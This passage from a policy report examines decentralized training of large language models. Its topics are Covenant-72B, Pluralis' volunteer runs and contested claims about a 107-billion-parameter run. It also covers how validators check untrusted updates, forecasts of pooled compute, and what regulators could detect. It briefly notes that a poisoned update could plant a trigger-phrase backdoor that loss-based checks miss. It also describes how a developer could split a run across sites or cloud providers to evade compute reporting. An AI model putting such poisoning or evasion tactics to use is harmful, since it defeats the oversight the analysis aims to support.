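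Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the comparison is uncontrolled, because the three models differ in their data, training recipes, number of training tokens and the way they split text into tokens. Most of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection of web pages that did not exist when Meta trained LLaMA-2. For the last 14 billion tokens, the team switched to a richer mixture that was about 27 percent instructions and answers, 15 percent code and 13 percent math. The switch improved results on the more complex tests and slightly lowered scores on some of the simpler ones. Better data could therefore account for the lead on MMLU and could also be hiding a loss of quality from training over the internet.

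Measuring that loss would require training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, which would cost about as much as the original run. Lidin and colleagues saw gains on MMLU and the two ARC tests in small experiments that compared their optimizer with ordinary AdamW on identical data. The full-sized model's scores support only the conclusion that training with strangers over the internet did not prevent it from reaching roughly the level of a good 2023 model.

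The chat model fine-tuned from it followed instructions better than K2's chat version (64.7 against 45.5 on IFEval) but did worse on grade-school math problems (63.9 against 79.0) and on a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8).

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models at the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B hardly changed this gap, since its training compute is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. It used about a seventh as much compute as DeepSeek V3 and about a twentieth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

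Covenant-72B also used little hardware. An average of 16.9 contributors supplied the updates used in each round. With eight B200s each, they had about 135 chips, or roughly 300 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 has more than a million. At the reported averages, the run needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 81 days without interruptions.

Covenant-72B also lacks kinds of training that now matter as much as pretraining. Its developers left reasoning examples out of the fine-tuning data and trained the chat model on texts of at most 8,192 tokens. Some reasoning models write more than that to answer a single hard problem.

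### The claim to a 107-billion-parameter run

When Covenant-72B appeared, the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had already trained the "largest decentralized AI model on record" with China Mobile in July 2025. The model had 107 billion parameters and, according to the release, was trained over ordinary internet connections of 1 Gbit/s.

The research behind the claim instead describes a laboratory test of a method for decentralized training, with no outside contributors or distant sites. In *DiLoCoX*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 160 Nvidia A800 GPUs in 20 servers and slowed the traffic between the servers with a standard Linux tool to emulate a slow network. The paper mentions this limit only for data parallelism, so the pipeline stages inside each replica may have kept their fast links.

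The test was also short. The model trained for 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the text used for INTELLECT-1. Qi and colleagues don't give the total number of tokens processed, which could include many passes over the same articles, but they report a speed of 3,728 tokens per second. At that speed, a full month of training would process less than 10 billion tokens and use about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of INTELLECT-1's total. Processing as many tokens as were used to train Covenant-72B would take more than nine years.

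The results also suggest that the model had barely begun to learn. Its loss was 4.20, which is equivalent to guessing among about 67 equally likely tokens. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the same method for the same number of steps reached 4.27. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their losses aren't strictly comparable, but a model with 80 times as many parameters should have done much better.

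Qi and colleagues call the reduction in model quality from their method negligible. But ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 3.90, which is equivalent to choosing among 49 equally likely tokens, while their method's loss is equivalent to choosing among 67. That gap is large compared with those of the other methods described above. The 357-fold speedup in the press release is relative to ordinary data parallelism, which processed 10.4 tokens per second on the same slowed links. The release also calls the research peer-reviewed, but the site it names posts papers without peer review.

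DiLoCoX is still useful engineering. The original DiLoCo needs a full replica of the model at each site, and an open-source version ran out of memory on the 107-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues split each replica into pipeline stages and gave every stage its own share of the outer optimizer. They also ran each exchange during the next round of training and applied the result one round late. The overlap raised the speed from 2,197 to 3,728 tokens per second, while the loss rose only from 4.15 to 4.20.

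In the same press release, 0G Labs said it had begun retraining the model publicly and would publish the weights, checkpoints and test results, which would let outsiders judge the new run. Until then, Covenant-72B has the better claim to be the largest model pretrained by independent contributors.

### Runs that accept home computers

A server with eight H100s or B200s is data-center equipment, so INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B mostly connected small parts of data centers over the internet. Pluralis Research is trying to use smaller machines. Its training system, described in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, gives each device one pipeline stage and keeps several copies of every stage, as SWARM does. Contributors can use gaming cards at home or rent machines from large cloud providers and online GPU marketplaces.

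According to Epoch AI, Pluralis held a volunteer training run for a 7.5-billion-parameter model before the end of 2025. The 8-billion-parameter run followed in June 2026. Backlist's *Pluralis is training an open model on consumer GPUs*, an item on a news aggregator, lists RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards alongside professional cards such as the L40S.

Fair Observer's opinion article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) states that the run used thousands of GPUs and took place entirely outside corporate data centers. Both claims are doubtful. The company lists instances from major cloud providers, which are in corporate data centers, among the machines in its runs.

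A snapshot of the run's public dashboard, published by Pluralis, shows that Pluralis itself operated 92 percent of the computing capacity and volunteers supplied 8 percent. The total was 28,420 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, about the peak speed of 29 H100s, so the volunteers' share was equivalent to two or three H100s. If 2,000 GPUs had been connected at that moment, they would have averaged less than a tenth of the speed of an RTX 4090. "Thousands" might be an accurate count of everyone who connected at some point during the run, and the volunteers' share may have been higher at other times.

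The dashboard's efficiency figures are more encouraging. For each trillion operations per second of capacity, the system processed 4.27 tokens per second, compared with 6.74 for conventional training on eight H100s. Reaching 63 percent of the conventional rate per unit of capacity with mixed cards over the internet is a good result for pipeline parallelism, which has to exchange data at every step. These figures don't measure the model's quality, however, and the dashboard had no test results yet. Quality is a concern because Janson and colleagues found that Pluralis' way of compressing activations raised the loss substantially.

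A month of training at the speed in the snapshot would take about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of INTELLECT-1's total. In September 2026, Pluralis trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 62.4 billion tokens. That is fewer than five tokens per parameter, far too few for a capable model, and Pluralis calls the run a systems test.

### Checking updates from strangers

The organizers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience chose their contributors. Anyone with the hardware could join Covenant-72B and be paid for useful work, so the run needed a way to handle contributors who might submit copied, faulty or harmful updates. Repeating a contributor's training would expose such updates, but it would take as much computing as the original work.

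Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, which tests whether an update improves the model. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards participants with its own cryptocurrency, TAO. A round went as follows:

1. Each participant trained for 30 inner steps on text assigned to it, then uploaded its compressed update to its own account at R2, a storage service run by the company Cloudflare. The address of the account was visible to everyone on the network.
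2. A program called the validator ran quick checks on all the participants, such as whether they were active and whether their copy of the model matched the shared one.
3. For some of the participants, the validator measured the model's loss on a small batch of text, applied the update and measured again. A larger fall in the loss earned a better score.
4. The validator combined these scores with a running ranking, similar to those used for players of online games, and selected at most 20 updates.
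5. Every participant downloaded the selected updates and applied their average.

The ranking makes up for the small samples. A weak update may score well on one batch of text by chance, but a participant who contributes little will fall in the ranking over many rounds.

The validator also looks for copying by testing each update on the participant's assigned text and on randomly chosen text. An honest update should lower the loss more on the assigned text, because the participant has just trained on it. For example, it might lower the loss by 0.004 on the assigned text and by 0.003 on the random text. An update copied from another participant has no advantage on the assigned text, and the score is negative if the random text improves more.

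A very large update can also do damage by dominating the average. The software prevents this by scaling updates relative to their median size.

On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of those updates entered the average. Some of the others failed the checks. Because there were more participants than places, a replacement was also ready whenever someone left. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 distinct identities on the blockchain over the whole run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants because an identity can change owners. However, one owner could also register several identities.

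The loss test measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, so it could miss an update that improves general prediction but also teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a particular rare phrase. Gauntlet is better suited to catching people who want payment without doing the work than to catching this kind of sabotage.

### The parts that remain central

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run, but contributors had little say over it. Covenant AI designed the model, chose the data and set the training schedule. When fewer people took part than planned, the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to make room for a longer run. When progress later stalled, after about 110,000 steps, the team cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. It also did the final fine-tuning outside the public run.

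The network had central points. The validator decided which updates counted, and all updates went through Cloudflare's storage service, so participants did not need to connect to one another directly. Using the service made it easy to join from behind a home or office router and gave the validator one place to collect the updates, but Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing the accounts.

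INTELLECT-1 depended on a master database that tracked which servers were active. All its servers also joined a private network from the company Tailscale, because the communication software could not work over public addresses. The private network slowed transfers between continents, and Jaghouar and colleagues planned to replace the software. In the June snapshot, Pluralis itself ran nearly all the hardware, although it says its models should belong collectively to the people who train them.

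Even the blockchain may have been less independent than it looked. After Covenant-72B came out, Covenant AI left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralization theater," according to *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, an article on the German cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO. The company alleged that Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder who had helped write the paper introducing Gauntlet, had far more control than the network's public image suggested. It also said that Bittensor had suspended token payments to its projects and taken away its moderation rights. According to BTC-ECHO, nobody had independently confirmed the allegations. If the allegation about payments is true, whoever controlled them could have cut off the rewards that attracted contributors, without access to any of their machines.

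## How much computing power scattered runs could gather

Covenant-72B showed that strangers can train a 72-billion-parameter model together, but on average only about 300 H100-equivalents contributed updates in each round. To match the largest data centers, a decentralized project would need thousands of times as much hardware. Jaime Sevilla's December 2025 review for Epoch AI gives the most complete estimate of how much hardware such projects could gather.

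### The gap and the growth rates

The largest active decentralized network at the time, Covenant AI's Templar, ran at about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could deliver roughly 300 times as much, about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, when training with 8-bit numbers at 30 percent of its peak speed.

Decentralized runs had been growing faster than frontier runs, however. Their training compute had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four every year, and the time needed to close it would be

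years = ln(gap) / ln(20 / 5).

For a 300-fold gap, this calculation gives 4.1 years, so decentralized training would catch up in early 2030. For the 1,000-fold gap between the largest decentralized runs and the largest models, it gives five years. Epoch AI's figure of five and a half years implies a gap of about 2,000-fold. The table shows how the catch-up time changes with the gap and the growth rates.

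| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier growth per year | 300-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | 4,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20× | 3× | 3.0 years | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 20× | 5× | 4.1 years | 5.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 10× | 5× | 8.2 years | 10.0 years | 12.0 years |
| 5× | 5× | Never | Never | Never |

The last column is there because the figure for Templar may be too high. At 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train, but its reported averages imply about 81 days and a speed of 7 × 10^16. The run averaged 24.4 participants with eight B200s each, which would have a combined peak speed of about 9 × 10^17 at 8-bit precision. The Templar figure may therefore be the chips' peak speed rather than the speed they achieved in training. In achieved speed, the gap between Templar and Fairwater Atlanta was more than 4,000-fold.

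An error in the growth rate matters more than an error in the size of the gap. Halving decentralized growth from 20-fold to tenfold doubles the time needed to close the gap, while making the gap 13 times larger adds about two years.

### What the 2026 runs add

The runs since then suggest that growth has slowed. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024 and used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI published in March 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23. Compute therefore rose eightfold in about 16 months, or roughly fivefold a year, the same rate as at the frontier. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and INTELLECT-1 may have been unusually large for its time, but the two Pluralis runs that followed Covenant-72B were smaller than it.

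Covenant-72B had fewer contributors than Lidin and colleagues had planned for, but Pluralis had more applicants than it would admit to its 8-billion-parameter run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes that run, which used 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days. Pluralis admitted about 60 contributed machines at a time, and 208 of the 612 different internet addresses that asked to join ever got in.

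Many people were eager to contribute, but they had little computing power to offer. Contributors supplied roughly half the run's capacity during its most stable period, compared with 8 percent in the dashboard snapshot. Machines in the stages open to contributors had an average peak speed of about 350 trillion operations per second. If all 612 applicants had joined at once with one such machine each, their combined peak speed would have equaled that of about 215 H100s, less than a three-thousandth of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity in November 2026.

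Pluralis required contributed machines to have at least 24 GB of GPU memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 Mbps. The median machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer normally has, so many contributors were probably using servers rather than home computers.

Open developers can also get much more computing power from a single donor. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a run for the open research project Marin, using GPU time donated by the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters per token, and Marin plans to train it on 18 trillion tokens by December 1. This would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the total for Covenant-72B.

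### Three guides to a ceiling

To judge how long fast growth could last, Epoch AI compared decentralized training with Folding@home, Bitcoin and the world's stock of AI chips.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, reached a peak speed of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A 100-day training run at that speed would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as the run that produced GPT-4.

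That total assumes that volunteers' chips could train a model at the speed they reached on proteins. Kryś and colleagues warn against this conversion because the two kinds of work differ. Folding@home's machines run separate simulations without needing to exchange data, whereas machines training a model together have to wait for one another or for the network. In the Pluralis run, GPUs did useful work at only 24 percent of their peak speed. If that percentage applied to Folding@home's figure, the total would fall to 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

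Many machines would also have too little memory to take part. The project had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, and few consumer cards at that time had the 24 GB that Pluralis required.

But chips are much faster now. If 280,000 people each contributed a machine like those in the Pluralis run, at the 20 percent of peak speed that machines in the open stages achieved, 100 days of training would total 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP before any loss from using so many machines. Few volunteers own such expensive cards, though. Folding@home reached its peak in the spring of 2020, when people wanted to help fight COVID-19, and its normal capacity was much lower. Training a language model may not attract as many people for as long.

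Bitcoin gives a much higher upper limit because it pays its contributors. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about one gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay defending decentralized training, compares electricity use instead of money. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 GW in 2022, more than the combined IT power of the 96 AI sites in Epoch AI's database in November 2026.

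The two comparisons differ by a factor of 17 because mining equipment is cheap for the power it draws. Under the cost assumptions in the Epoch AI review, a gigawatt of mining capacity costs about $2 billion, and a gigawatt of AI capacity costs roughly $30 billion. The comparison by cost is the better guide here, since miners' machines can't train models and a network would have to buy AI chips. Neither comparison shows that people would buy those chips. Miners earn bitcoins, which are easy to sell, while the reward for contributing to a training run depends on the value of a new token or of a model that doesn't exist yet.

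Payments can also shrink. Bittensor, the network that hosted Covenant-72B, cut the number of tokens it issues each day from 7,200 to 3,600 in December 2025, according to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*. Only projects that attract more money than they lose receive any of these tokens.

The largest pool is the existing stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The biggest data center at the time had about 300,000, so 2 percent of the stock would have matched it. Some chips sit idle for long periods, but the review gives no estimate of how many. Large companies own much of the stock and have little reason to lend spare chips to strangers when they can use them for their own work. Kryś and colleagues, writing in 2025, call for a proper estimate of how much computing power could be pooled from consumer cards and small or medium-sized clusters, which nobody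 had yet made.

Epoch AI concludes from the Folding@home and Bitcoin comparisons that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer training, their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. The review says this leaves room for three to six more years of fast growth. But runs growing 20-fold a year would reach these limits in 1.3 to 2.8 years.

If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year from about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2025, they would be near 5 × 10^28 FLOP after 2.8 years. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin would still be behind by a factor of about 16.

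### The loss from using many replicas

A scattered network would also need more compute than a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI starts from the 1.5-fold loss at eight replicas. If every further eightfold increase costs the same factor, the loss with M replicas is

loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ M).

A run with 64 replicas would need 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much compute as a centralized one, and a run with 512 would need 3.4 times as much. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, a run with 10,000 replicas would need 1.5^4.4, or about six times as much.

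This figure may be too high for large models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* found that using eight replicas raised the loss (prediction error) by 3.9 percent for a model with 35 million parameters, but by only 1.1 percent for one with 2.4 billion.

The paper's scaling law converts these percentages into compute. In ordinary training, prediction error was proportional to (parameters)^−0.095. The researchers trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count, which makes prediction error proportional to (compute)^−0.048. The table applies this conversion, then extends each result to 10,000 replicas using Epoch AI's method.

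| Parameters | Increase in prediction error, 8 replicas | Extra compute, 8 replicas | Extra compute, 10,000 replicas (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.9% | 2.2× | 35× |
| 335 million | 2.0% | 1.5× | 6.6× |
| 2.4 billion | 1.1% | 1.25× | 2.7× |

Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 therefore fits a model with a few hundred million parameters. A frontier model is hundreds or thousands of times larger, and its loss could be even smaller. But there is little evidence from larger models. With four replicas, prediction error was 0.18 percent higher than in ordinary training at 4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent higher at 10 billion, so the gap grew slightly with size instead of shrinking. The researchers didn't tune those two models as thoroughly as the smaller ones.

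Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates a higher compute overhead, partly from the same experiments. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, built a simulator of training over ordinary internet links. It predicts that a run needs about four times as much compute with 101 sites and 6.6 times as much with 625. For 625 replicas, Epoch AI's formula gives a factor of 3.5, and the trend for the 2.4-billion-parameter model gives 2.0. Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 replicas and describes most of its extrapolations as pessimistic.

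Nobody has tested thousands of replicas, and a small experiment wouldn't settle the question. If the 48 billion tokens used to train the 2.4-billion-parameter model were divided among 10,000 replicas, each would get 4.8 million tokens, or about 2,300 passages of the length used in the experiments. Even with one passage per step, each replica would synchronize only 78 times. A fair test would need a much larger model, far more text, and a comparison run on a single cluster.

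The extrapolation may also miss problems caused by batch size. In the scaling-law experiments, the best total batch size grew only as the number of replicas to the power 0.34. At that rate, the best total batch for 10,000 replicas would be about 23 times as large as for one, and each replica's share would be about 1/440 as large. As replicas are added, the shares may become too small to keep a site's chips busy.

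### Who would accept the cost

A network that needs six times as much compute can compete on price only if each operation costs less than a sixth as much. Volunteers who already own their hardware might come close, since they pay only for electricity and wear. Pluralis says scattered machines can also use cheap local power, such as landfill gas, and avoid cooling, which it puts at about 40 percent of a data center's operating costs. Avoiding cooling probably saves less relative to modern AI sites, since cooling and all other overheads account for 23 percent of the electricity in Epoch AI's database. Pluralis also concedes that small devices may do less computation per watt than data-center chips.

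Reliable price comparisons don't exist. 0G Labs, citing *Forbes*, claims that its approach costs about 95 percent less than centralized training. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that decentralized projects don't typically report their total costs.

Using the simulator, Rahman roughly estimates that a developer who has to buy the hardware would need $31 million of equipment to match 10^25 FLOP in a single cluster, if the links ran at 100 Mbps. That is about three times the centralized cost. Links of 1 Gbps would lower the cost to $13 million, while links of 10 Mbps would raise it to $2.8 billion.

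These estimates allow up to two years for training, far longer than a competitive developer could normally spend. While hardware, methods and budgets keep improving, a run that starts later can overtake one that lasts too long. Rahman uses an earlier formula for the longest useful run:

T = 1 / (g_hardware + g_software + g_investment)

Each g is a continuous yearly growth rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. With factors of 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the rates add up to 2.67 and the limit is about four and a half months. Finishing in that time instead of two years would take more than five times as much hardware. Unlike a company trying to lead the field, a community that only wants a useful open model could ignore the limit.

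Frontier companies therefore have little reason to train over the public internet. They can afford efficient data centers, and Kryś and colleagues expect them to adopt any useful improvement in decentralized training. Companies short of electricity can link a few large sites with fiber, which avoids most of the loss from using thousands of replicas.

Smaller developers may accept a moderate loss because they can't get a large cluster. *AuroraRL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning across scattered GPUs, describes groups that rent chips from several cloud regions or companies, or pool the machines of several laboratories. They do this to get more capacity, protection from outages and easier access to hardware.

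A developer trying to avoid regulation might accept a much larger loss. Rahman considers the extra cost currently unattractive but thinks some developers would pay it if rules blocked them from training openly.

### Whether decentralized developers will reach the frontier

Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

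The argument for feasibility starts from INTELLECT-1, which sent its updates at 8 bits per value. Halving the bits and sending only a quarter of the values would let the same links support a model eight times as large. Training that model would take 64 times as much compute, because the best amount of training data grows with model size. Sending updates while training continues could double the model size again and quadruple the compute. Together these steps would allow a 160-billion-parameter model trained with about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is still well short of the frontier, but Covenant-72B has since compressed its updates more than four times as much as this calculation assumes. Each site would also need more memory, since the weights and running averages of a model that size would fill 24 H100s.

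The best argument against Epoch AI's conclusion is that volunteer projects are a poor guide to what a paid network could do. Pluralis argues that Bitcoin's growth shows how much computing power one protocol can gather once contributors expect to profit, and that a network could start with small, specialized models and expand from there. High training costs would matter little if the result were one of the best models available, because many paying users would share them. Pluralis plans to collect that revenue through a system in which each contributor holds only part of the model. Avraham and colleagues argue that this lets contributors keep the model's value instead of giving it away with the weights.

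Pluralis has a commercial interest in this argument, but it does point out a weakness in the forecast. If paid training grew as Bitcoin mining did, past volunteer projects would be a poor guide to its limits. There is little sign of such growth so far. The largest run paid its contributors in tokens and still attracted fewer than planned, and its organizer has since left the network that issued the tokens. Growth on Bitcoin's scale would also require tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and a network would have to compete for them with the largest technology companies. On balance, the evidence therefore favors Epoch AI's conclusion, more because hardware and money are scarce than because links are slow.

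Regulators can't rely on that shortage alone, because legal thresholds stay fixed while chips improve. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total from the Folding@home comparison, would be far smaller than frontier training runs but twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

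## What facility-level monitoring would miss and what it would still see

California's law has the highest training threshold of those described so far, at 10^26 FLOP. No volunteer network has come near that total, but a large company could afford it. A run of that size is therefore a good test case for what a monitor would notice as a developer spreads the hardware over more sites.

### Dividing one run

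Suppose the developer allows 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips do useful work at 40 percent of their peak speed. Their combined peak speed must then be

10^26 / (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4) ≈ 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the developer needs about 29,000 of them. At 8-bit precision, half as many would be enough.

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, the run's 29,000 chips would draw about 40 MW in total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports a similar figure for the Colossus data center in Memphis, which in March 2025 had 200,000 chips and required 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. Colossus's hardware cost $7 billion, so 29,000 chips at the same average price would cost about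 $1 billion.

The table divides the run among up to 1,000 sites, ignoring the efficiency lost by spreading it out. The household figures assume that 300 MW would supply 250,000 homes, as in the same paper.

| Sites | H100s per site | Power per site | Equivalent homes | Signs at each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,000 | 40 MW | 33,000 | Substation, cooling equipment, generators, permits |
| 10 | 2,900 | 4 MW | 3,300 | Some cooling equipment and generators, permits, energy reports |
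| 100 | 290 | 400 kW | 330 | High electricity use for one building |
| 1,000 | 29 | 40 kW | 33 | Very few |

Even the undivided run is small by the standards of satellite monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study of satellite images to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers and lack the usual visual features. The run's cluster would also have fallen below the 2023 executive order's threshold, which was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A monitor would have a good chance of finding a 40 MW site, but more through permits and utility records than through satellite images.

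Those records become more important when the training is split across ten sites. A European Commission regulation requires operators to report on any data center in the European Union with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. All ten sites would meet that threshold, but none would if the training were split across 100 sites. The regulation supports an energy rating scheme, so an authority would learn that a 4 MW site existed but not what its chips were used for.

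With 100 sites or more, a monitor could learn little from the buildings. Many commercial buildings use 400 kW, and 29 chips fit in a few equipment racks.

Spreading the run out would also require more chips. By Epoch AI's formula for the efficiency lost to extra replicas, a run with 1,000 replicas needs 3.8 times as much compute to reach the same result. The developer would then need about 112,000 H100s, which would cost $4 billion and draw 150 MW in total. Each building would still be hard to find, but the chip purchases would be easier to notice than those for a single site.

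### One company linking very large sites

The biggest companies have a different reason to spread out, since few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a design for a company that wants 10 GW. It calls this decentralized training, although one company would own and coordinate everything.

The design starts from 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, spread from Illinois to Philadelphia and south to Georgia. Each has roughly 300 to 800 MW of capacity that it seldom uses. The company would build a data center near each plant and connect the sites in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Together the data centers would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4, in about 100 days.

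Epoch AI deliberately chose a case that demands a lot of the network. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites use ordinary data parallelism, so they exchange gradients after every step. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. The design allows another quarter of a second per step for the exchange, so the network adds at most five days to the run.

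Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1.15 million gigabits, which a link carrying 6 million gigabits per second would transmit in about 190 milliseconds. The exchange therefore fits within the quarter second. Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the fiber and switches would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the data center buildings and $150 billion for the computing racks.

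A monitor could still see all of these sites. The smallest would draw about 300 MW, as much as Colossus did in March 2025, when it was the world's leading AI supercomputer. It would hold about 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the 2023 cluster threshold. Utilities would also know about the sites early, because requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process. Some companies avoid part of that wait by generating their own power, but gas turbines on that scale are also easy to spot.

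However, 23 data centers training one model look much the same from outside as 23 data centers doing unrelated work. An authority would need the company's records or information about its network traffic to add up the run's total compute. Because a single company owns all the sites, the authority would at least know whom to ask.

Companies also have good reasons not to divide their hardware further than they must. Each extra site adds a point of failure, requires more permits and complicates the software. A single campus can run any training method, including future ones that might need more communication than long-distance links allow. Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt. Beyond 10 GW, it expects networks whose sites range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. Recent construction fits that forecast. The record for power at a single site has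 doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The design study also considered networks of more than 1,000 sites. It found little advantage in very small data centers, except perhaps that they are easier to conceal.

### One developer using many modest sites

Detection weakens most when a single developer spreads a training run across many modest sites. The developer doesn't need to recruit anyone, so it can keep the run quiet.

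In the 100-site version of the example, an inspector who found one site would see 290 chips. That cluster could easily belong to a research group, since most universities had at most a few hundred GPUs in 2024, according to Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. The inspector could not tell from the hardware that 99 similar sites were working on the same model.

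*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's compliance, acknowledges that inspections for undeclared clusters become harder as decentralized development becomes more successful. It says whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip should remain useful even when clusters are small, because neither depends on recognizing a building.

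The developer may not own any sites. Kryś and colleagues describe a form of compute structuring in which a malicious customer splits a training run into smaller workloads and rents capacity for them from several cloud companies at once, so that no single company sees an order large enough to report. Low-communication training makes this much easier because the workloads need to combine their results only occasionally.

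Cloud companies might notice a divided run from the amount of data each workload sends and the addresses it communicates with. Kryś and colleagues think this would be difficult unless the companies shared information. They also consider work on identifying customers and monitoring workloads too slow to keep up with the risk, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt compute structuring.

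Rahman estimates that training runs spread across sites below proposed registration limits could exceed existing compute thresholds, with hardware costs rising from millions of dollars at 10^24 FLOP to billions at 10^26. Many organizations could afford millions, but a cost of billions would exclude nearly everyone except large companies and governments, regardless of monitoring.

### How far ownership and fiber help a monitor

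Heim and Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that people were overstating the threat to oversight. Their main argument was that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, so governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Cloud companies also already record how much computing each customer uses. If they shared these records, they could identify a customer who divided a training run among several of them.

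Transformer's account of the argument adds that each data center in a frontier run would still be too big to hide, and that if a developer somehow made them small enough, connecting them would take huge amounts of fiber and the construction work would attract attention.

The claim about fiber fits Epoch AI's 10 GW design well. Its ring needs about 120 fiber pairs along the whole route, and laying them would require permits in many states and 4,800 kilometers of digging. Analysts already know about Microsoft's fiber contracts, which are for the same kind of network.

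The claim is much weaker for low-communication training. In its main comparison, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 400 times less data than data parallelism. The same reduction would cut the requirement for the 10 GW ring from 6 million gigabits per second to 15,000. Each fiber pair in the design carries about 51,000, so the company would need less than a third of one pair instead of 120 pairs, and it might be able to rent that capacity on existing routes. Nobody has tried Streaming DiLoCo on a model close to 72 trillion parameters, so this estimate only illustrates how much the required bandwidth depends on the training method.

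A monitor who watched only for new fiber would have missed two training runs of smaller models. Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter run across the United States needed no special network, and the contributors to Covenant-72B used ordinary internet links.

Whether each site is too big to hide depends on the run's total power. A 5 GW frontier run divided among 100 sites would still need 50 MW at each, which is around the size where satellite monitoring starts to work. Divided the same way, the 40 MW run in the example would need only 0.4 MW at each.

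Low-communication methods weaken the ownership argument less, because they don't reduce the number of chips a run needs. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The world total was about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, so everyone else together owned about 4.6 million, half of what the 10 GW design would need.

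For runs near the legal thresholds, ownership is a weaker safeguard. The 29,000 H100s in the example are about 0.2 percent of the world total, and the chips the five companies don't own would be enough for about 150 such runs. A developer would still have to rent the chips or buy them for around $1 billion. A monitor would therefore have to watch more possible owners than Heim and Pilz's dozen, though probably still a manageable number.

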